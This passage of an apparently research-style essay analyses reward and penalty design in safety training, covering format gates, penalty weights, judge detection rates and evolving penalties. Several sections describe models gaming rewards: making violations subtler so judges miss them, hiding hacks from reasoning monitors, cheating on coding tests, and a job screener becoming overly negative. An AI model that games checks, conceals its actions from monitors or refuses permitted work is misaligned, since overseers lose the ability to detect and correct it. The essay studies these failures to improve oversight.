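Most of the designs above penalize format errors least. In the psychiatric interviews of Schmidgall and colleagues, an unreadable tool call loses 0.5 points and a contraindicated treatment loses 3. Several other designs reverse part of this order. Three give no reward to an answer in the wrong format, however safe it is, and another penalizes omitting information more than inventing it.

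### Multiplying safety by a format check

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a small model to reason about possibly harmful requests before answering them. The model must write its reasoning between two markers and its answer after the closing one. The reward is

$$r = r_f \cdot \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for harmful requests} \\ r_n & \text{for harmless requests} \end{cases}$$

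where $r_f$ is 1 if both markers are present in the right order and 0 if not. For harmful requests, a moderation tool rates the answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. If the highest rating $m$ is below 0.1, $r_s$ is 1, and otherwise it is $1-m$. For harmless requests, $r_n$ measures helpfulness. The formula is a gate like the one in OpenAI's safe-completions, but format controls it instead of safety.

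Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, use a stricter version:

$$R = R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{struct}} \times R_{\text{quality}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{struct}}$ checks the markers, and $R_{\text{quality}}$ is 0 if a judge model detects endless repetition or gibberish. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a score from GPT-4o. A response to a harmful request earns half a point for safe reasoning and half for a safe answer. A response to a harmless request earns half a point for recognizing why the request might look risky and half for helping.

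The main argument for these gates is that a grader must be able to separate the answer from the reasoning to grade it properly. Kim and colleagues' moderation tool rates only the answer, and GPT-4o receives the reasoning and the answer as separate inputs. Liu and colleagues also want to stop the text from degenerating during training. Another advantage is that a simple rule can check format, whereas open-ended answers depend on noisy judges that a model can game, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*.

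The drawback is that the reward no longer separates a harmless slip from harm:

| Response to a harmful request | Kim and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, correct markers | 1 | 1 |
| The same refusal, closing marker missing | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer rated 0.9, correct markers | 0.1 | 0.5 if the reasoning was safe, otherwise 0 |

In both systems, a harmful answer can receive a higher reward than a refusal that is perfect except for a missing marker. For example, if a GRPO group scored with Kim and colleagues' reward contains two correct refusals, the harmful answer and the refusal without its marker, their advantages are +1.00, +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10. Training therefore discourages the badly formatted refusal more than the harmful answer.

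When Kim and colleagues test their models, they grade the whole output if the closing marker is missing, which weakens the argument that such answers can't be graded. A training reward could do the same and subtract a small amount for the format error. This might penalize reasoning that mentions a danger only to reject it, but it would preserve some difference in reward between a safe answer and a harmful one.

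How much this matters depends on how often the format breaks. Kim and colleagues first taught their model the markers with worked examples, and under one kind of attack, 99.89% of its responses had the closing marker. Under another, which tries to force a harmful answer in place of the reasoning, only 68.65% did. In that second attack, 92.79% of responses with the marker were safe, compared with 83.82% of those without it. A missing marker is therefore only a weak sign that a response is unsafe. A comparison model trained only to imitate examples kept the marker in 91.85% of its responses to the same attack, so the gate doesn't guarantee good format under attack.

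Neither paper tests the gate separately. Kim and colleagues vary the training examples, the mix of requests and the source of the safety score. Liu and colleagues report that ordinary GRPO made a 7-billion-parameter model resist 99.91% of harmful requests, but the model failed to fully answer 74.33% of harmless ones. Their complete method lowered this failure rate to 31.00%, and the model still resisted 97.07% of harmful requests. Most of the improvement came from adding harmless requests that contained the same alarming words as harmful ones, which alone lowered the failure rate to 28.67%.

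Liu and colleagues also found that safety can come to depend on the prompt's format. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model resisted 99.04% of attacks in one test, but only 77.74% when the researchers removed the standard markers around the user's message. Their method includes a training term that reduces this dependence.

### Structure before content

The case for putting format first is stronger when another program will read the output. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write recipes as JSON, a text format that software can parse. One missing brace can make the whole recipe unusable. Their reward adds up scores for valid JSON, required fields, formatting, correct content and length, and gives the most weight to validity and required fields.

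Hu and Wu describe this as approximating a lexicographic preference, the kind of strict order that ProMedical uses for safety. But a weighted sum enforces such an order only if it meets the dominance condition. Leaving out the small length penalty, that requires

$$w_{\text{valid}} > w_{\text{fields}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{format}} + w_{\text{content}},$$

because the formatting score has a maximum of 0.8. With weights of 3 for validity, 2 for the fields and 1 for each of the others, an unparseable but otherwise perfect recipe gets 3.8. A valid file with none of the required content gets 3.

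In their experiment, content didn't suffer from the emphasis on structure:

| Method, same 4-billion-parameter model | Valid JSON | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 80.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with this reward | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| Software that blocks invalid output | 100% | 79.5% |

If software can force the correct structure while the model writes, as in the last row, the reward can mainly measure content instead. In Hu and Wu's tests, enforcing the structure made generation up to six times slower, though the delay might be worth it for high-stakes uses.

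A small open experiment trained a model with half a billion parameters on 100 school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for putting its answer in the requested tags. Correct formatting rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. Most of the drop in accuracy came within 20 training steps.

Rewarding only accuracy had the opposite problem, since correct formatting fell from 39.0% to 6.2%. A reward weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format raised accuracy from 25.8% to 32.5% and correct formatting to 83.8%. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact figures aren't reliable. The collapse also doesn't carry over directly to a gate, which multiplies the two scores, so a wrong answer in perfect tags earns nothing.

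### Invented and faulty lookups

Some rewards treat one kind of procedural error as fatal and another as minor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, let a model decide whether to look up safety rules before it answers. The rules are in a separate document with 107 entries, which the model searches with a tool. The reward is

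$$R = P_h P_f (R_s + R_c - P_r).$$

$R_s$ is the safety score, and $R_c$ gives a point for answering a harmless request that sounds risky. $P_r$ is 0.4 for each faulty lookup, such as one with a missing search term. $P_h$ is 0 if the model invents a lookup, and $P_f$ removes the reward in the same way if the tool call has broken syntax or the response lacks its reasoning or its answer. The main cases work out as follows:

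| Response | Harmful request | Harmless request that sounds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct response, one faulty lookup | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Needless refusal | n/a | 0.5 |
| Unsafe answer that does what the user asked | 0 | 1.0 |
| Invented lookup or broken format | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues added the severe penalty because their models sometimes made up rules and claimed to have retrieved them. There is good reason to treat this differently from a faulty lookup, because an invented rule looks just like a real one and the user may never learn that the model based its decision on it. When a search term is missing, by contrast, the tool can report the problem and the model can try again.

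The formula also produces some odd rankings. A correct refusal with four faulty lookups would score −0.1, below an unsafe answer with no faulty lookups. An unsafe answer to a harmful request with one faulty lookup scores −0.4, but if it also breaks the format, it rises to 0 because the gate multiplies the score by zero. On harmless requests, an unsafe answer scores twice as much as a needless refusal.

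The full method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 65.66% to 98.87%, while over-refusal stayed at about 6%. The Qwen3Guard safety model both supplied the rewards and graded the tests, so the gain may partly reflect how that model scores responses. The method combines supervised examples, the lookup tool and an adjustment to the advantages, so the result can't show whether the order of the penalties helped.

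Because the model looked up rules too often, Wang and colleagues tested one extra penalty, which subtracted 0.1 for each lookup on harmless requests. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped looking up rules for such requests entirely. GRPO's normalization probably explains why such a small penalty had this effect. If eight responses are all correct and half of them used a lookup, their rewards are 1.4 with the lookup and 1.5 without it, and the advantages are −1 and +1. A penalty of 1.0 would give the same advantages. Compared with GRPO without this penalty, over-refusal rose from 4.42% to 5.51% and the average score on general reasoning fell from 76.49% to 74.51%.

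### Missed and invented instructions in PRISM

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, put coverage ahead of hallucination. PRISM is a monitoring tool that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model was given. These may include a covert one, such as an order hidden in an email to favour a certain supplier. If the true list has $K$ instructions and PRISM's report has $n$, the reward is

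$$r = 1.0 \cdot \text{coverage} - 0.4 \cdot \text{hallucination} - P_{\text{len}},$$

$$P_{\text{len}} = 0.15\,\max(0,\, n - 1.5K) + 0.15\,\max(0,\, 0.5K - n).$$

Coverage is the share of true instructions that the report includes, and hallucination is the share of reported instructions that have no basis. Gressel and colleagues weight coverage more heavily than hallucination because a person auditing the report can see an invented instruction but would not notice that a covert one is missing. The length penalty stops the model from padding its report or combining everything into one item.

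Suppose a model has six instructions, one of them covert. A report can then have between three and nine items without a length penalty:

| Report | Coverage | Hallucination | Length penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five true items, covert one missing | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Six true and two invented | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Six true and three invented | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Six true and four invented | 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
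| All six merged into one item | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The model can invent up to three instructions and still earn more than if it misses one. A fourth makes the report too long, and the length penalty then lowers the reward below that for missing one. This penalty can matter more than hallucination. On simple requests, GPT-5.5 recovered 91.9% of the instructions from the response text alone and invented none, but its average reward was 0.396. The gap corresponds to about three and a half excess items per report.

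The weights don't fully match the reason for them. Missing the covert instruction lowers coverage by one-sixth, the same amount as missing a request for short sentences. If the danger lies in covert instructions, they should count for more than ordinary ones.

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised average coverage from 69.1% to 76.7%, and hallucination fell from 3.7% to 2.0% despite its smaller weight. Coverage of covert and injected instructions rose from 67.2% to 76.0%, so the tool still missed about a quarter of them. GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training, graded the same reports more strictly but also found improvements in both coverage and hallucination. The experiment compared training with the whole reward to training without it, so it doesn't show whether weights of 1.0 and 0.4 work better than equal weights.

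The hallucination rates are also low partly because the definition of hallucination is lenient. If the prompt sets a limit of 300 words and PRISM reports 100, the judge doesn't count this as a hallucination, though the mistake does lower coverage.

### Which error costs more, and who would notice

The argument behind PRISM's weights applies to other systems too. The penalty for an error should depend on the harm it does and on the chance that someone catches it in time. Suppose an error does 100 units of harm if nobody notices it and 1 unit if somebody does. If it goes unnoticed 90% of the time, the average harm is 90.1 units. If it goes unnoticed 1% of the time, the average is 1.99 units. The penalty should then be about 45 times larger in the first case, even though an unnoticed error does the same harm in both.

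By this standard, a missing reasoning marker should get a small penalty, because software can always detect it and request another attempt. The person on warfarin can notice missing headings but probably not a missing warning about ibuprofen. An invented lookup should get a large penalty because it hides the lack of evidence.

An auditor who has the full prompt can check a PRISM report for invented instructions, but a false report of a hidden goal is harder to disprove when the prompt is long or incomplete. Gressel and colleagues warn against using the reports as the sole basis for punitive or high-stakes decisions. If an operator automatically shut down an agent whenever a report mentioned a hidden goal, nobody would review the false alarms, and a weight of 0.4 might be too low.

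The right rank for a format error can also depend on the setting. A broken alert about a drug interaction is obvious in a chat window, but if a hospital's software silently discards alerts it can't read, the same error becomes a missed warning. Before setting the weights, a designer therefore has to ask what harm each error would do where the model will be used, and who would notice it.

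## How models avoid penalties without making fewer serious errors

Every penalty, veto and gate described so far works only when a scorer notices the error. A model can raise its reward by making fewer errors, by making errors the scorer tends to miss, or by avoiding any action that might bring a penalty. The training score may look equally good in all three cases.

### When a violation pays

Suppose a violation adds $\Delta$ to an answer's utility, the scorer detects it with probability $q$, and a detected violation loses $\lambda$ points. The average change in reward is

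$$\Delta - q\lambda,$$

so the violation pays whenever its gain exceeds the penalty times the chance of detection.

ProMedical's reward model detects 86.8% of violations, so a penalty of 1.2 lowers the reward by only about 1.04 on average. If the maximum utility is also 1.2, an otherwise perfect answer with one violation gets an average reward of about 0.16, more than the worst safe answer, which gets 0. A penalty above 1.38 would bring that average below 0, but no penalty would put every unsafe answer below every safe one, because the reward model doesn't penalize the 13.2% of violations it misses.

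That compares the two most extreme answers. The usual alternative to a violation is a decent safe answer, so the gain from violating is smaller. If recommending ibuprofen to the person on warfarin adds 0.6 to the utility, it raises the expected reward only when the chance of detection is below 50%, so a detection rate of 86.8% is more than enough to discourage it.

False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. If the scorer flags a share $f$ of safe answers, the expected penalty for violating is only $\lambda(q-f)$ higher than for complying. With false alarms on 5% of safe answers, the penalty of 1.2 is effectively 0.98.

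### Why training can lower the detection rate

Geng and colleagues measured the 86.8% on a fixed set of benchmark answers, but training changes the answers. Suppose the average is made up of two kinds of violation, each adding 0.6 to the utility:

| | Obvious violations | Subtle violations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all violations | 90% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 92% | 40% |
| Average deduction at a penalty of 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
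| Average change in reward | −0.50 | +0.12 |

Training discourages obvious violations and reinforces subtle ones. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 90 obvious violations and 10 subtle ones before training, and 60 violations, all subtle, afterwards. Violations have fallen by 40%, but the number the scorer detects has fallen by 72%, from about 87 to 24. Its detection rate has dropped from about 87% to 40%, although the scorer hasn't changed. If it also filters answers before they reach users, the number of violations that get through rises from about 13 to 36.

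A model can learn to avoid penalties in these ways without knowing that a scorer exists. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses measurements from before training to predict which exploits a model will learn. These measurements include how often the model produces each kind of wrong answer and how often the judge mistakenly accepts it. In the two cases where a second exploit followed the first, the second fooled the judge more easily. Between the two events, the judge accepted 68% to 100% of responses with the later pattern, compared with 39% to 93% of those with the earlier one.

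The size of the penalty can also affect detection. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) models this with a "detection frontier", the lowest chance of detection at which a model can obtain a given reward. The paper assumes that more reward always means more exposure, at a rate that never falls. Suppose the chance of detection is the square of the gain over a compliant answer, so that tiny violations are almost invisible. The average payoff of a violation with gain $g$ is then $g - \lambda g^2$, which is highest at $g = 1/(2\lambda)$:

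| Penalty | Most profitable gain | Chance of detection | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.3% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Each time the penalty doubles, the remaining violations gain half as much reward and are only a quarter as likely to be detected. This is an improvement if violations that gain little also do little harm, but that often isn't true in medicine, where a wrong dose may add very little to an answer's score and still kill someone.

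Detection can also fall when the scorer reads the model's reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) studied models whose training rewarded behaviour that conflicted with a constitution, a written set of principles. A judge rated their reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated, arguing for a conclusion the model was going to reach anyway). Motivated reasoning increased on every task during training. The judge detected this increase, but the paper warns that such justifications can also persuade a monitor that a harmful action was acceptable.

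A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute suggests how large that effect can be. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. At those rates, a penalty of 1.2 would average 0.97 and 0.59 per violation, respectively. OpenAI hasn't said how many records the comparison used or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning, and in other tests, access to the reasoning helped monitors find problems.

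### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

In October 2026, Google published a case from its own training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the company's safety work on a new model. It included an analysis of a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

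- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last figure is a share of the hacks, so it understates the change if the number of hacks also rose. If hacks increased by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by what the model said would have concluded that the penalty was working.

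In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop, though this compares only two runs.

Google responds by not "using monitor outputs as a training signal or intervention", a policy the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This keeps the monitors useful but gives up a direct way to discourage the behavior they detect.

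The rewards of Doctor-R1 and DeShortcut-Align also depend on the model's reasoning. Nobody has shown that this leads their models to hide errors, but the published safety rates can't rule it out because they don't measure whether the models' written reasoning matches their actions.

### A job screener that became too negative

A model can also escape a penalty by avoiding the action that might trigger it, as chat models do when they refuse harmless requests. *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* (Jain, Singhvi and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a half-billion-parameter model that selects or rejects job applicants. In early experiments with GRPO, aggressive penalties made the model excessively negative.

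This may have been a sensible response to the reward. If the penalty for wrongly selecting someone is ten times the penalty for wrongly rejecting someone, and correct decisions earn no reward, the model should reject every applicant who is less than 91% likely to be qualified. It then wrongly selects few people without getting any better at recognizing qualified applicants.

Jain and colleagues softened the penalties. In the final version, the decision itself has a weight of 0.4 in the reward and scores as follows:

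| | Applicant is qualified | Applicant isn't qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Select | +2 | −1 |
| Reject | −2 | 0 |

With these values, selecting someone increases the expected reward whenever they have more than a 20% chance of being qualified. Accuracy on 104 test applications rose from 89.4% before reinforcement learning to 91.4% after it.

Reinforcement learning improved the reported scores without reducing the most heavily penalized mistake, rejecting qualified applicants. The model rejected 9 of 61 qualified applicants both before and after training. The gain came from selecting fewer unqualified applicants, down from 2 of 43 to none.

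The case shows that harsh penalties can coincide with excessive caution, but not how much the penalties contributed to it. Jain and colleagues don't publish the original penalties or measure the failed runs. The softer penalties also weren't the only safeguard, since they describe using a very low learning rate, a single pass through the data and a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The applications and job descriptions were artificial.

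### Adding penalties as new exploits appear

If training keeps finding new exploits, the designer can keep adding penalties. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this automatically with a method called Dynalize. The reward at training step $t$ is

$$r_t = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j,$$

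where $r_{\text{RM}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list of penalties, and $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds that the answer shows behaviour $j$.

Every five training steps, a large language model receives 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups, along with which ones training is reinforcing. It can propose one new penalty, but only if the behaviour it targets appears in at least two groups. A penalty is removed from the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

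Baldo and colleagues trained one model to reply as a clinical counsellor and another to write short stories. They compared the reward model's score with separate benchmarks of quality:

| | Reward model's score near the end | Benchmark at its peak | Benchmark near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, evolving penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
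| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, evolving penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In both the counselling and story-writing tasks, the run with the higher training score produced the worse model. Without the added penalties, about 60% of counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs of answers showing the exploits to its roughly 30,000 training examples, but its accuracy on test data rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they used it to train the language model again, the reward score still rose while the benchmark score fell, and most of the exploits were different from before.

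Most of the improvement in counselling was in style. The benchmark's score for natural, unformulaic communication rose by 1.14 points compared with the run without penalties, while clinical accuracy and competence rose by only 0.19. The method also has no tiers. Every penalty is worth 0.5, so a model loses as many points for an overused opening word as for a lapse in clinical judgement.

Rare errors are harder to catch. In 200 training steps, the proposing model has about 40 chances to detect a behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in one answer in a hundred has about an 80% chance of ever appearing in two groups of the same sample, compared with about 2% for one that occurs in one answer in a thousand. The method is therefore good at finding frequent behaviours, but it would probably never penalise an occasional fatal dose. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that it can act only on behaviour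 that already appears in the samples.

They also found that patterns spread to the reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. In the run without penalties, the share of reasoning that named the source of the story prompts, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward avoids the direct pressure in Google's accident, but training on answers can still change the reasoning.

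### Penalties for known exploits

A simpler approach is to write fixed rules against exploits that designers have already seen. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, targeted two that occur in training on medical multiple-choice questions. In one, the model states its choice in the reasoning section without any reasoning. In the other, it writes its reasoning outside that section. The reward is

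$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{early}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}.$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a wrong one in the wrong format. $P_{\text{early}}$ depends on how closely the reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and $P_{\text{structure}}$ is a fixed penalty for putting too much text before the reasoning section.

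They trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and tested each on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from another. The share of answers with an exploit changed as follows:

| Model | Familiar questions, without penalties | Familiar questions, with penalties | Unfamiliar questions, without penalties | Unfamiliar questions, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 23% | 5% | 45% | 20% |
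| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 6% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties worked well for Qwen, but on unfamiliar questions Llama exploited the format slightly more often, and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Tarek and Beheshti suggest that those questions required knowledge the model didn't have.

The same rules determine both the penalties and the exploit count, so some of the improvement may come from exploits that the rules no longer detect. Both exploits also concern how the reasoning is presented, so a well-presented argument that recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin would trigger neither penalty.

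The weights are also too small for a penalty to cancel the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a correct answer has an early-answer penalty of 0.7, which removes 0.35 points. If the answer keeps its full point for being correct, which the published formula leaves open, it scores 0.65, while honest reasoning that leads to a wrong answer scores 0. A model that often gets the answer right without reasoning would still benefit from the exploit.

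### A second judge from another model family

A second judge raises the detection rate if it catches violations that the first one misses. If two judges each find 86.8% of violations and their mistakes are independent, together they find 98.3%, so a penalty of 1.2 averages 1.18 per violation.

Judges are unlikely to miss errors independently, however, because some errors are harder for any judge to detect. In the earlier example, two judges that each catch 92% of obvious violations and 40% of subtle ones would together catch 95.8% of all violations. The detection rate for subtle violations would still rise from 40% to 64%, and their average payoff would fall from +0.12 to −0.17, so the model would no longer benefit from them on average.

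According to Exame, the UK AI Security Institute warns that models of the same family may share blind spots. If a second judge misses exactly the same errors as the first, it catches nothing new. Choosing the second judge from another family makes shared blind spots less likely but doesn't rule them out, since developers often train on similar text.

A second judge also adds false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and either can impose the penalty, up to 10% of safe answers lose points. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms, but if the judges' mistakes are independent, it would also reduce detection from 86.8% to about 75%.

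Two judges may disagree about the same answers. Tarek and Beheshti had GPT-4o and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, grade answers to 50 questions. For the model trained with penalties, the correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.31 on accuracy and practically zero on format and reward hacking. A low correlation could mean that the judges detect different problems, that at least one is unreliable, or that nearly all the answers got the same score. The only way to find out which is to compare the scores with careful human labels.

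A second judge can be more informative if it stays out of training. Once its verdicts affect the reward, training favours errors that both judges miss. If it only evaluates the finished model, it adds no deterrent, but a growing gap between the two judges' verdicts can reveal that the training judge is missing more errors. Baldo and colleagues used judges from other model families in this way to check GLM 5.2, which had both proposed the penalties and graded the main counselling benchmark. Kimi K3's scores showed nearly the same improvement, from 3.59 to 4.05 near the end of training.

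### The case for a large penalty

A designer who uses large penalties can reply that they reduce the reward for harm even when the detector is imperfect. Without a penalty, each kind of violation in the example would add 0.6 to the reward, and training would reinforce both. With the penalty of 1.2, obvious violations lower the reward on average, and subtle ones add four-fifths less than they would without it. Any penalty above 1.5 would make subtle violations lower the average reward too.

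*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) supports this reply with a mathematical model in which the number of copies each instance of an AI system leaves depends on its behaviour. The smaller the penalty for a violation, the more selection favours completing the task over obeying the rule. The small Doctor-R1 experiment also gives this reply weak support.

The reply is right about incentives as long as the detection rate stays well above zero. If only 10% of the subtle violations were detected, the penalty would have to exceed 6, and GRPO would cancel much of the increase.

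Explicit instructions are another alternative to penalties. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five of them cheated to satisfy the test, in 88% of cases overall. After the researchers added one sentence stating whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. Such an instruction needs no detector, but it works only if the designer can foresee the conflict and the model can recognize it. For example, telling a model that safety comes first wouldn't prevent an error caused by not knowing that warfarin and ibuprofen interact.

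Some current models have low cheating rates. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Several other developers' models cheated in at least 10% of runs. The results don't show whether penalties, clearer instructions or better training tasks explain the lower rates.

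### What data would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would train copies of one model with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a large one, keeping everything else the same. At several points in training, clinicians who don't know which version they are reading would grade a random sample of answers, including some that the training judge had passed. If serious errors fell about as fast in the clinicians' grades as in the judge's, supporters of large penalties would be right that they reduce serious errors. If errors fell only in the judge's grades, the penalty would be making them harder for the judge to detect. The clinicians would also have to count refusals and omissions, because otherwise a model could score well by giving hardly any advice.

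The samples would have to be larger than those in most of the medical studies. Lai and colleagues had 500 cases in the Doctor-R1 experiment, where the rates were 0.8% and 1.8%. Researchers would need about 2,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between those rates.

An audit of the judge could also predict trouble. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models against verifiers whose mistakes it could measure exactly, and summarized the loss of true reward as

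$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ measures how badly the verifier misranks answers, $u$ is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differ, and $\beta$ depends on the direction of the mistakes. Verifiers that overrated answers did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking as those that underrated them. A separate implementation confirmed the direction but not the exact constants, and the uncertainty about the ratio is large. The finding suggests that a judge's missed violations deserve more attention than its false alarms, though false alarms still encourage over-refusal.

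Even a large audit before training can miss a rare exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a pattern absent from all 4,000 samples could still occur in as many as one in 1,300 answers, so researchers need to repeat the audit as the model changes. *Steering RL Training* provides a benchmark for comparing remedies on a small model that learns to exploit its reward only during training. Starting with this benchmark would take less compute, but the remedies would still need to be tested on clinical errors. Many serious medical errors occur because the model doesn't know the correct answer, whereas in a benchmark like this one it could have given the correct answer.
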